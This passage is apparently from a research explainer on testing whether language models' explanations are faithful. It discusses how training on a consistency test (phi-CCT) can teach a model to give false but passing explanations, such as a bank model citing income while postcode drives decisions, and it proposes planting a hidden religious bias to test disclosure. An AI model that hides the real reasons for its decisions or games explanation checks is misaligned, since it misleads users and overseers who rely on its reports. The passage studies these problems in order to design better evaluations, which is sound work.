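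Africa and Mani did not test explanations, but training models to explain themselves consistently could cause the same problem. If the bank's model always gives income as the reason, however the tester words the question, training its explanations to agree with each other would reinforce the false reason. Self-alignment could remove the postcode's influence, but only if the training cases vary postcode independently of income. Africa and Mani recommend running safety tests both before and after consistency training.

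### What a trained-on score can still measure

After training a model on phi-CCT, a developer can still use the test on new questions to see whether the model has learned to mention influential words of the kind it practised on. But passing becomes much weaker evidence that the model's explanations are faithful in general, because training may have taught it to give unfaithful explanations that pass. In the earlier example of the bank's files that separate income from postcode, only 10% of unfaithful explanations passed, so a pass raised the chance that an explanation was faithful from 50% to 90%. If training raised that 10% to 70%, a pass would only raise the chance to 58%.

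Researchers could distinguish changes in explanations from changes in behaviour by reporting how often each factor influences the answer before and after training, as well as how often explanations mention it. If the postcode flipped 40% of the bank's decisions before training and 5% afterwards, most of the improvement would come from changes in the decisions. Admoni and colleagues combined original answers with explanations from the trained model, which gives similar information, and other studies could easily do the same.

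Held-out tests should also differ in kind from the training task. A model trained on inserted adverbs could be tested on Matton and colleagues' changes to whole facts, and a model trained with one simulator could be tested with human predictors. To check for self-knowledge, a tester could train a different model to explain the original model's answers under the same reward. If the second model did equally well, the score would not depend on information available only to the original model.

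The hardest test would plant a reason that the model has an incentive to hide. Researchers could train a model to favour one religion in lending decisions and to conceal this, then train it to disclose harmless influences, and see whether it starts to mention religion. They would also have to check that religion still affects its decisions, since otherwise the model would have nothing to disclose.
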